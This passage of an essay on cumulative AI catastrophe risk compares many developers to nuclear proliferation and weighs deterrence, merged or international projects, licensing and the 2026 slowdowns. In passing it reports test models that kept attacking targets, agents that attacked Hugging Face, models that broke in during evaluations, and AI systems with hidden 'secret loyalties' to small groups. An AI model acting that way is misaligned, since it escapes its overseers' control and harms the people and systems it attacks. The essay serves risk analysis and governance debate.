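Developers can also copy one another's mistakes. Anthropic, Google and Meta all used Irregular, presumably because it was good at difficult tests, so its error affected all three. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the incidents as a problem in the supply chain for testing rather than four separate model failures. A supply chain problem explains the open connection but not why the models kept attacking. Shared remedies can also spread mistakes. If five developers adopted identical checks and each retrained its model ten times, the checks would have the same blind spots for all fifty models, and only one dangerous model would need to get through.

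Successes can mislead developers too. In July Anthropic was cautiously optimistic because its internal research model had ended its attack after identifying the target as real. When researchers later reran the model from earlier points in the same record, it continued the attack in most cases, and Anthropic now thinks the original stop may have been luck. Google's confidence in Gemini rests on three such stops. They may reflect better training, but Google would need to repeat the situations many times to know how often Gemini stops.

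## The nuclear proliferation debate as a comparison

Since the early 1980s, political scientists have debated whether the world becomes more dangerous as more states acquire nuclear weapons. Their debate, like the one about AI developers, concerns a growing number of actors, each of which could cause a disaster. It can also draw on a long historical record. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, and nobody has used one in war since 1945.

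### Why more might be better

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz is the best-known optimist about nuclear proliferation. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981), he argued that governments start wars when they expect to win without heavy losses or think they could bear defeat. With ordinary weapons, a country has to defeat the enemy's army before it can destroy the enemy's cities. With nuclear weapons, it can destroy the cities even while losing, so an attacker risks its own destruction for a limited gain. Preventing an attack by threatening punishment is called deterrence.

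Waltz thought deterrence needed very few weapons. A poor country could deploy ten real warheads and ten dummies and let its enemies guess at the total. No general could promise to find and destroy every real one at the first attempt. Waltz also expected new nuclear states to be at least as careful as the old ones, because weak states have more to fear. Libya's ruler Muammar Gaddafi, often cited as too reckless to have the bomb, kept his border fighting with Egypt in 1977 within limits.

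Waltz preferred a gradual spread of nuclear weapons to either a rapid spread or none. Seven states had acquired them in 35 years, and he thought this slow pace gave governments time to learn to live with them. He accepted that a small state might one day use its weapons, but thought such a war would devastate a region without drawing in the superpowers or ending the world.

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and William Riker (1982), in *An Assessment of the Merits of Selective Nuclear Proliferation*, put part of this argument into a formal model. (The author of the AGI race model is a different Bueno de Mesquita.) They assume that a conflict may turn nuclear if only one side has nuclear weapons, but is unlikely to if both do, because each fears retaliation. The danger then comes from pairs of states in which only one is armed. As more states acquire weapons, the number of such pairs rises, then falls,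 reaching zero when every state has them.

The table applies this to a world of ten states in which any two are equally likely to come into conflict. The last column uses invented risks that a conflict turns nuclear, 5 per cent when only one side has nuclear weapons and 1 per cent when both do.

| Nuclear states out of ten | Share of pairs that are unequal | Chance that a conflict turns nuclear |
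|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 20% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 36% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 56% | 3.0% |
| 8 | 36% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 0% | 1.0% |

Even if the model is right, the world is on the rising part of the curve. With nine nuclear states among the 193 members of the United Nations, about 9 per cent of pairs are unequal, and with eighteen it would be 17 per cent. This is why Bueno de Mesquita and Riker recommend spreading nuclear weapons only to states that face a nuclear-armed enemy. Most pairs of countries will never fight, so arming a few states might remove the most dangerous inequalities. The model also depends on the risk between two armed states being close to zero. If that risk is 1 per cent, a fully armed world is no safer than one with a single nuclear state.

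### Sagan's reply

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, doubts that this risk is so low. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a book he wrote with Waltz, Sagan (2003) lists three conditions for stable deterrence: no state attacks a rival that is still building its first weapons, each side's weapons can survive a surprise attack, and nobody sets off a weapon by accident or without permission. Waltz expects states to meet these conditions because it is in their interest. Sagan answers that armed forces control the weapons, and that large organisations often fail to act in their country's interest. They follow fixed routines, settle for the first acceptable option, and rarely change a procedure until it has failed. The branches of the armed forces also compete with each other for money and status.

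Sagan tests this mainly on the United States, because its professional forces and firm civilian control should make it a hard case for his theory. In 1954 a study group working for the American military chiefs favoured starting a war with the Soviet Union before the Soviets had enough hydrogen bombs to threaten America. President Eisenhower rejected the idea, partly because he could not see what anyone would do with a ruined continent. The US Navy's leaders did not want missile submarines, which became the hardest part of the American arsenal to destroy, and civilian outsiders had to push for them. Soviet routines had similar problems. The Soviet navy put up a beach sign telling fishermen not to anchor near a secret communications cable to a submarine base, and an American submarine crew found the cable and tapped it.

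Sagan also found several near-accidents from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962:

- On 28 October, officers at the North American air defence command received a report that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. A radar operator had loaded a test tape that simulated an attack. Staff discovered this only after the expected explosion did not happen.
- At Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, the air force secretly put nuclear warheads on nine of its ten test missiles, then launched the tenth on a test that it had scheduled before the crisis. Nobody considered that Soviet intelligence might know about the warheads and mistake the launch for an attack.
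- At a base in Montana, officers altered their missiles so that they could launch them without outside authority. When investigators came, someone changed the evidence to hide this from senior commanders.

The air force hardly changed the procedures involved, and American commands repeated many of the same risky operations during another alert in 1973. Extra safety measures could also create new dangers. The air force kept a bomber carrying hydrogen bombs circling above its radar station at Thule in Greenland, so that it would still get a warning if the station went silent. If the bomber had crashed and a bomb had gone off, commanders would have had what looked like proof of a Soviet attack. In January 1968 a bomber with four hydrogen bombs did crash near Thule. The ordinary explosives in the bombs went off and scattered radioactive material, but there was no nuclear explosion.

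Sagan expects newer nuclear states to have worse problems. They have less money for safety devices, and many develop their weapons in secret, without outside criticism. United Nations inspectors in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War thought its bomb design so unstable that a rifle bullet might set it off. Neighbours such as India and Pakistan have only minutes to decide whether a warning is real. A leader who fears dying in a first strike may let junior commanders launch, as Saddam Hussein did with chemical and biological weapons in 1991. Each new arsenal also adds storage sites where somebody could steal a weapon or rival factions could fight for control in a civil war.

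### Eight decades without nuclear war

Both sides cite the absence of nuclear war as evidence. Waltz finds it odd that people expect a violent nuclear future after a peaceful nuclear past. Sagan compares the Cold War to walking across thin ice, which two countries managed once. The Arms Control Wonk post *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate unfair because Waltz has to be right every time and Sagan only once.

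The absence of nuclear war in the 77 years since the Soviet Union became the second nuclear state makes a high yearly risk unlikely, but not a moderate one. If the risk had been 3 per cent a year, the chance of 77 years without a nuclear war would be about 10 per cent, so the risk was probably lower. But the chance would be 46 per cent at a yearly risk of 1 per cent and 93 per cent at 0.1 per cent, so the record cannot settle which is closer to the truth. By the cumulative-risk formula, a yearly risk of 1 per cent would mean a 63 per cent chance of war over the next century, while 0.1 per cent would mean a 10 per cent chance. The near-accidents suggest that the risk was not tiny, though an optimist can reply that people caught the error each time.

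AI developers have a much shorter record, and none of their systems has yet been capable of a critical attempt. The years without an AI catastrophe are therefore weaker evidence than the years without nuclear war.

### Why only nine states have the bomb

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be fifteen or twenty nuclear powers by 1975. Waltz expected that there would someday be ten, twelve or eighteen, and cited an estimate that more than forty countries could build a bomb. Only nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and South Africa dismantled the ones it had built.

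One reason is that the materials are scarce. Even a state that knows how to design a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium to build one, and making either takes large, expensive plants that spies and satellites can often find. More than four fifths of the money the United States spent on its wartime bomb project went to producing these materials.

Another is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. All members except the five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 promise not to acquire one, and in exchange they can receive civilian nuclear technology. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The treaty did not stop Iraq, a member, from running a secret weapons programme in the 1980s, or North Korea from leaving in 2003 and testing a bomb three years later. But it made cheating riskier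 and gave neighbouring states some reason to believe each other's promises.

Security guarantees also helped. Waltz calls them the strongest means the United States has to persuade a country not to build a bomb, especially when American troops are stationed there. Many South Korean officials thought their country would lose more in American support than it would gain from its own weapons. However, Sagan's *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* questions the assumption that states want the bomb mainly for military reasons. A guarantee would do little to satisfy a government that wanted the bomb for prestige.

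Waltz gives American policy less credit and thinks most countries that could build weapons saw no need for them. Statistical studies have not settled which causes mattered most. If the treaty succeeded mainly because few states wanted the bomb, an arrangement for AI modelled on it would work much less well.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Waltz's case is about deliberate attacks. A government may decide not to launch a missile because it fears retaliation, but that fear does not prevent an accident, or a mistake by a developer that sincerely believes its system is aligned. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) makes a similar distinction among three dangers of a race between the United States and China: falling behind the rival, starting a war, and losing control of the technology itself. The first two are familiar from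 earlier arms races, but the third is new. A misaligned system might still hold back if it expected other systems to defeat it, but that depends on its goals and its judgement of the odds, and it could act without any government's approval.

Deterrence in Waltz's sense also requires each side to know roughly what the other can do. Anyone can see what a few warheads would do to a city, so he thought nuclear powers would rarely miscalculate. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments could each believe they were ahead.

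Waltz also thought that a nuclear state could stop adding weapons once it had enough. New American missiles didn't make Soviet ones useless, because missiles don't have to fight one another. AI systems, however, might have to fight other AI systems. A model that defends a computer network against this year's attackers may fail against next year's, so a country or company that stops improving its models could lose its protection. This gives AI developers a reason to keep racing that nuclear states, in Waltz's view, did not have.

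AI also spreads faster than nuclear weapons did. On average one state acquired the bomb every nine years, and Waltz's case depended on such a slow pace. Open-weight models that nearly match the best closed models appear within months of their release, and millions of people can download them. Someone who accepts everything Waltz wrote about nuclear weapons could therefore consistently oppose publishing the weights of a dangerous model.

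Sagan's argument applies to AI more directly, because it concerns how organisations handle dangerous equipment. OpenAI's slow response to its agents' message board and Anthropic's narrow search of its own tests resemble the failures Sagan found in the air force, where senior commanders often did not hear of safety problems and risky procedures stayed in use. If he is right, each additional developer of dangerous systems adds its own chance of an accident, however well-meaning its leaders are. But nuclear accidents are less dangerous than critical attempts in one respect. Although a single accidental explosion would be a terrible disaster, most of humanity would survive it and governments could learn from it.

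### What could take the place of uranium

Controls on nuclear material work because nobody can copy uranium, whereas anyone with a model's weights can copy them in minutes at almost no cost, and the original owner may never notice. Researchers who want an AI equivalent of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty therefore usually propose controlling specialised chips. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", proposes that member states regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and jointly restrict the supply of chips to states outside the agreement.

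Like enrichment plants, advanced chips are expensive, and few companies can make them, but smugglers already bring large numbers of them into China. The amount of material needed for a bomb changes little from year to year, so international inspectors have been able to use a fixed threshold for decades. They count 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one weapon. But on most estimates, the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls at least threefold a year, so a threshold for AI would have to fall just as fast and would soon cover a great many ordinary computers.

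Ownership and civilian use also make a treaty harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. Governments built and own nuclear weapons, which have no everyday use. Private companies lead AI development, and their customers use the same models for programming and office work that an attacker might use for hacking. A government that gave up nuclear weapons lost a means of defence, but one that gave up frontier AI might also lose a large part of its economic growth. Under the nuclear treaty, countries could get civilian reactors in exchange for promising not to build bombs, because a reactor and a bomb are different objects. A similar exchange may be harder for AI, because the same model weights may be both useful and dangerous.

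Hatz reports these objections from several critics, who also argue that AI work is hard to detect and that people disagree about its risks. She replies that a comparison can be useful even where it fails, since it shows which policies will not transfer. Secrecy is one example. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work she reviews, notes that Soviet spies got into the wartime bomb project despite its tight security. He concludes that AI developers should not postpone safety work until just before they build a powerful system, because rivals would be close behind and leave them little time for it.

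The nuclear precedent also shows that a treaty depends on timing and on terms that rivals will accept. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it. Boudreaux and colleagues, cited by Hatz, say the Soviets saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance, and argue that the later treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Some researchers still want to revive the idea of international control for AI. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) counts the nuclear treaty among the strongest precedents because independent inspectors checked whether countries kept their promises.

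### Deterrence between AI powers

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), modelled on the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They argue that if one superpower is close to building superintelligence, its rival has reason to sabotage the project first, because the superpower could lose control of the system and put the rival's survival at risk, or keep control and dominate the rival. If both sides know this, neither will try to build superintelligence alone. The sabotage could range from covert operations and cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres.

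MAIM is meant to deter states from building the AI system at all, whereas mutual assured destruction deters them from using weapons they already have. That suits the problem of misalignment better, since a system that is never built cannot be misaligned. But it requires a credible threat of preventive attack, and governments have often held back from such attacks. In the 1960s American officials considered destroying China's nuclear programme and asked the Soviet Union to help or at least to stand aside. Moscow refused, and the Americans gave up the idea, partly for fear of Soviet retaliation. Soviet leaders considered a similar attack on China in 1969 but did not carry it out.

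Attacks on nuclear programs have had mixed results. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes an Iranian air raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1980 that did only minor damage. Israel destroyed the reactor the following year, and Waltz thought this made Arab governments more determined to get nuclear weapons and more careful to hide their work. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. These attacks show that governments will sometimes use force to stop a dangerous project, but the countries attacked did not yet have nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China do.

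The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, finds the proposal interesting but thinks it depends on all sides sharing certain beliefs. Each must believe that another power takes superintelligence seriously, that it would act to stop a rival, and that its action would either succeed or lead to total war. He cites North Korea, which bet correctly that nobody would go far enough to stop its bomb. A threshold for superintelligence is also much vaguer than a nuclear test, so leaders would be tempted to convince themselves that a rival had not reached it. He doubts that delaying a rival by a few months through sabotage would achieve much.

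Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, are more favourable to deterrence. They argue that it would slow both sides, whereas a race speeds both up, although deterrence would probably delay progress rather than stop it permanently. They mainly worry that developers will learn to protect their projects against hacking and sabotage. Missiles would then be the only remaining threat, and each side would have to decide whether destroying a data centre was worth the risk of war.

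MAIM would also cover only part of the cumulative risk. A superpower can watch a rival's largest data centres, which take years to build and are hard to hide. It would have much more trouble finding a company that trained an equally dangerous model two years later for a small fraction of the cost, or a group that had stolen the weights.

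## Reducing the number of developers or attempts

Governments could lower the cumulative risk more directly by allowing fewer critical attempts. Merging the developers would help only if the new project built and ran fewer dangerous systems than the separate companies would have. If it combined the chips and staff of five companies and trained as many models as all five, the number of attempts would stay the same. Without a merger, the five companies would still make fewer attempts if a regulator had to approve each large training run and sometimes refused.

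### One project in place of five

If five developers each make one critical attempt with an independent 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, the cumulative risk is 22.6 per cent. A single project making one attempt would be safer than the five combined if its own risk was below 22.6 per cent, so it could be four times as risky as each of them and still reduce the total risk.

That margin shrinks if the project makes more attempts, or if the five companies' systems would have tended to fail together. In the earlier example, where every developer relies on the same possibly flawed method, five attempts carry a total risk of 9.7 per cent, so a project making one attempt is safer only if its risk is below that. The table gives the highest average risk per attempt that a single project can have without being more dangerous than the five companies. The last column assumes that the project's attempts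 also share one method.

| Attempts by the single project | Break-even risk if attempts are independent | Break-even risk if attempts share a method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 9.7% |
| 2 | 12.0% | 6.5% |
| 3 | 8.2% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 2.5% | 4.8% |

To keep the same total risk, a project that makes ten independent attempts must make each one much safer than if it made only one. When attempts share a method, those after the first few add little risk, and a merger would change the risk mainly by making the developers more or less careful.

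### A single national project

Hadshar and Davidson consider what would happen if Western countries merged all their frontier projects or closed all but the leading one. Since almost all the Western developers are American, the result would in effect be an American national project. Hadshar and Davidson compare how one project and several projects would affect racing, information security and concentration of power.

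A merger would remove the race between Western companies. Hadshar and Davidson think this gain might be modest, since teams inside one project can also compete, and a government could slow several companies by regulating them. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling the American companies' chips could speed them up now and lengthen their lead, which would make it easier to pause later, at the dangerous stage. But China might merge its own companies in response, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of advanced chips. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas might also slow the American project. And if politicians had justified the project as a way to beat China, they might find it hard to pause even with a long lead.

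Merging companies in one country may not reduce the total risk if it makes a rival country's companies hurry. Suppose three American and two Chinese companies each make one attempt with an independent 5 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the American companies merge and make a single attempt at the same risk, the total risk falls from 22.6 to 14.3 per cent. But if the merger also makes the Chinese companies hurry, so that each runs a 10 per cent risk, the total is 23 per cent, slightly higher than before the merger. If the Chinese companies also merged and made one hurried attempt at 10 per cent, the total would be 14.5 per cent, so a Chinese merger would add less to the total risk than two Chinese companies hurrying separately.

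Hadshar and Davidson cannot tell whether merging projects would make information theft more or less likely. One reader objected that several projects are only as secure as the weakest one. Hadshar and Davidson replied that the American government could probably protect two to five projects at one of the two highest levels that security experts define.

Their main worry is concentration of power. Competing companies have to sell their best systems to many customers at low prices, which spreads the benefits and leaves the rest of the world stronger. A single project could keep its best systems for itself. It would also work more closely with the government, because it would not have to share the president's attention with other projects. If the project's leaders, or the president, then tried to seize power, no Western rival would have comparable systems to resist them.

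Hadshar and Davidson also worry about "secret loyalties", which are hidden tendencies in an AI system to serve its developers or some small group. For example, a system that advises ministers might subtly favour one of them. With a single project, fewer outsiders would have the skill and the motive to find such a tendency. They concede that fierce competition could also leave such tendencies undetected, because a chief executive in a hurry has an excuse to skip the checks. But they think that a successful coup during very rapid growth could lead to a permanent dictatorship, and that losing the possibility of many different kinds of society would be very bad even without a permanent dictatorship.

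Careful design could reduce these dangers. Rules could require the project to let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, and forbid it to lobby politicians or invest in news organisations. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such rules would hold once the project was very powerful. A monopoly would not need to sell its products to survive, as a company with rivals does, so it would sell them only because the rules required it.

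They conclude that centralising is probably harmful on balance, but they are very unsure and think nobody should be confident that it would be good. Their conclusion depends partly on their estimate that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment is below 10 per cent, which is lower than many researchers' estimates. On that estimate, a merger could reduce the risk by less than 10 percentage points, so it would be a mistake if it raised the chance of an equally bad dictatorship by 10 points. Someone who put the risk from misalignment at 50 per cent would have much more to gain from a merger and could reasonably accept more political danger.

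Some people who dislike the idea of a national project still want to start designing one, because they think it is inevitable. Hadshar and Davidson don't think it is. Rising training costs favour fewer projects, but two projects can split the market and both stay in business if revenue is more than twice the cost of training. Competition law also works against monopolies, and the government can get involved through defence contracts without owning a company.

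They think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement is greater than the difference between one project and several. For example, a single project might do only pre-training and safety testing, then pass models slightly weaker than its best to private companies. Or several companies might need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable system. The second design would reduce the number of attempts without giving one organisation control of all the best models.

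### How many projects are enough

Scher replied to Hadshar and Davidson that fewer projects mean fewer chances of catastrophe. He added that regulation strict enough to solve the problem would itself be a kind of centralisation, because one authority would decide who may train which model, when and how. Davidson prefers to use "centralisation" only when a single project does all the pre-training. The distinction matters because a regulator that can refuse permission to train controls the number of attempts but does not have a superhuman system that it could use to seize power.

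Another reader of Hadshar and Davidson's post thought the most important effect they had missed was that centralisation would probably slow AI progress enormously. The reader cited nuclear fusion, where many groups were learning quickly in the 1960s until governments concentrated their money on one expensive type of reactor. Some replied that fusion progress had to wait for better magnets and electronics, and others pointed to the Manhattan Project, which progressed rapidly under central control. The reader answered that almost nobody in the West had been working on a bomb before the project, so it was a new effort, not a merger. Neither case shows what would happen to AI, where a merger would combine companies already working at full speed. Hadshar and Davidson accept that slower progress could be an advantage, but would prefer to slow the dangerous work specifically rather than make everything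 less competent.

Oversight might be easier with one project, since inspectors would have one set of software and one management to check. But the inspectors would probably work for the same government that ran the project. Companies also learn from each other's public failures. Anthropic found three break-ins by its own models in July 2026 only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its records. A single project would have no competitors' disclosures to learn from, and a secret one might keep its own incidents from outside researchers. A flaw that its staff overlooked could then remain in every model it trained.

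Independent evaluators could replace some of that outside scrutiny. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, but Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies are withholding some of it to protect their trade secrets. A government project would also have military secrets to protect.

The quality of the people in charge could matter more than any of this. One reader stopped weighing the advantages of an American project, expecting that if one began soon, President Trump would appoint someone who would ignore the dangers and rush ahead. This forecast concerns only one administration, but it shows how a single project could exceed even the generous 22.6 per cent limit. A reckless leader would affect every attempt, rather than one in five as with five companies.

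Treating attempts as independent helps to explain why a commenter on Davidson's side of the debate preferred two projects to either one or six. If a second project makes as many attempts as the first, the total risk falls only if having a rival cuts the risk of each attempt by about half. If that risk falls from 8 to 4 per cent, for example, the total is slightly lower than with one project, and the second project also makes it harder for the first to seize power. Going from two projects to six would then increase the total risk unless the four newcomers cut the risk of each attempt to about a third, from 4 to 1.35 per cent. A first rival seems more likely to halve the risk of each attempt by exposing faults than four more are to cut it by two-thirds, especially if they also intensify the race.

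If the projects share most of their flaws, extra attempts add less danger, but extra rivals also catch fewer flaws. The commenter gave no figures, and nobody has measured how much a first rival lowers the risk.

### An international project

An international project would try to keep the advantages of a merger without giving one country control. Forethought, which also published Hadshar and Davidson's analysis, set out a design in January 2026 in *An international project to develop AGI*, part of *The International AGI Project Series*. The paper models the project on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first worldwide satellite communications network.

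The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, as well as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which make essential parts of the chip supply chain. Other countries, including China, could buy a smaller share. The members would hire one or more companies to build AGI and would ban frontier training outside the project. Under the draft treaty, a member would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10^27 calculations, and inspectors would check that the model was not learning to automate AI research.

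The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to make routine decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or publish its weights, would require two thirds of the votes, so the United States would need partners holding about another 15 per cent, which is exactly what the other eight founding members would hold together. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries. The leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres, and each member would hold only part of the encrypted weights.

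These rules would make it much harder for a single government, a company or a small group of officials to misuse the system, which is the main reason Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives for preferring control by several governments. If AI systems began improving very quickly, the first project to build AGI might become so powerful that it was in effect a world government. If a company ran that project, the system might obey its chief executive. With several democracies in control, the others could still oppose one that became authoritarian.

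The plan is more likely to reduce the number of developers than the number of attempts, because it provides for much larger training runs than private companies would fund, and each could be a critical attempt. The safety benefit would come from members being able to slow down, since no competitor would be close behind. Forethought thinks even being able to pause for a few months at a time could be very valuable. But partners who had paid for the project might press for quick results, and the American majority could set the pace of everything except major decisions.

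Forethought expects that an excluded country afraid of permanent domination might steal the project's model weights, take risks to catch up or even attack the data centres. The plan therefore offers non-members a share of the profits, access to some of the models and a promise to respect their sovereignty, if they do not train frontier models themselves. A country would have to trust that promise just as the project was becoming too strong for anyone to enforce the promise.

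Some readers of Hadshar and Davidson's post wanted a single global project. One argued that there is a stronger case for merging American and Chinese efforts than for merging American companies, because the American government can regulate its own companies but nobody can regulate both superpowers. Another doubted that either government would put more effort into the joint project than into a secret one that copied its results. Hadshar and Davidson think an agreement between the two governments is very unlikely.

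Forethought's proposal is still a research note. Its writer tentatively called an international project the best feasible option, but has become more hesitant, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to solve alignment. Forethought does not plan to continue the work. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for something looser, a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis endorsed the pact on 30 November 2026, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reprints an Axios article.

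### Banning or licensing dangerous training

A treaty could also limit training without limiting the number of developers. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent superintelligence until developers could build it safely. Members would cap the size of training runs, track AI chips to verify compliance, and ban research that could make the caps ineffective. People could keep using existing systems. The draft comes closest to stopping new critical attempts altogether, but Scher and colleagues accepted that governments did not yet have the political will for it.

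Even a successful ban would leave some risk from cheating. Suppose a secret project had a 10 per cent chance each year of making a critical attempt, and that such an attempt, made in haste and without outside help, had a 20 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. The yearly risk would be 2 per cent, and after about thirteen years the cumulative risk would reach 22.6 per cent, the same as from five ordinary attempts. The ban would still be worth having if researchers used the time to make later attempts much safer. The caps would also have to keep falling as training became cheaper, which would make cheating harder to detect.

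In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), because he believes that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. Mowshowitz points out that the objection about authoritarian states applies only to a pause that leaves China out. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included everybody, and he finds no argument in the essay that Anthropic can build such systems safely.

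Amodei also rejects the picture behind the urn argument, in which AI development is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks developers and governments can change the odds. He is right, but small risks still add up over many attempts, and one company's precautions do not lower the risk at another company that does not follow its example. Amodei accepts this last point, which is why he wants a law.

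Amodei's outline comes close to a licensing system. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes a plan in which government agencies or licensed private testers would examine frontier models for dangers such as loss of control. Regulators could block a release, a training run or a company's internal use of a model. Amodei would have a qualified agency set thresholds based on what a model can do, which he prefers to limits on computing power. If a model crossed a threshold without matching improvements in safety, its developer could not go ahead.

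Licensing goes further than the minimum standards governments have adopted, because it lets a regulator stop an attempt in advance. It might also drive out small developers. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that only large companies, and not start-ups, can afford to follow. Amodei would apply the law only to companies at or near the frontier, which answers Sacks's objection for now. But a company that reached a dangerous level of capability three years after the leaders would be far behind the frontier by then, and the law would cover it only if the threshold stayed fixed while the leaders advanced.

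### The slowdowns of 2026

Frontier companies began to discuss slowing down together in the summer of 2026. In July, 1,171 of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. It argues that every company and country is under strong pressure not to slow down alone. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) noted that there was still no formal agreement in August, though the White House planned to vet frontier models before wide release and Hassabis had proposed a body to test them.

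On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies admit outside evaluators, that democratic countries and their companies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He worried that within six to twelve months, a group of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over much of the internet. Within nine hours, the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

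Some companies have since slowed their own development. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Anthropic has postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

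A wait postpones attempts without cancelling any, so it reduces the total risk only if the risk per attempt falls with time. Suppose a company builds a dangerous model every four months and a 60-day wait stretches this to six. If research halves the risk per attempt every year, starting from 5 per cent, the wait lowers the total risk over all later attempts from about 22 to 16 per cent. A 14-day wait lowers it only to 20 per cent. If the risk instead halves with each model the company builds, the total is 9.7 per cent with or without a wait.

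Amodei thinks a pause would have been pointless in 2023, when models were too weak to show the dangerous behaviour that researchers needed to study. He compares studying those models to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He believes researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

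On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that society should limit how much more capable than people superintelligence becomes, because even an aligned system might otherwise be beyond human control. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist admits that laboratories calculate it differently. OpenAI also wants many companies to succeed, because competition helps to prevent a concentration of power. Its plan would therefore limit the most dangerous attempts without reducing the number of developers.

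Companies may not be able to agree on such limits among themselves. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that a joint slowdown by competitors could count as an illegal cartel, and that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether it would be lawful. A law would remove that difficulty, but Congress had passed none eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, and the White House accord of September remained voluntary. The American government has set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents, but it does not limit what either country may train.

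According to Ya Libnan, many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and some want to stop training new ones. Anthropic says it will extend its delay if its safety work has not progressed enough by January. Meanwhile it is continuing smaller research projects, which will make up for some of the lost time.
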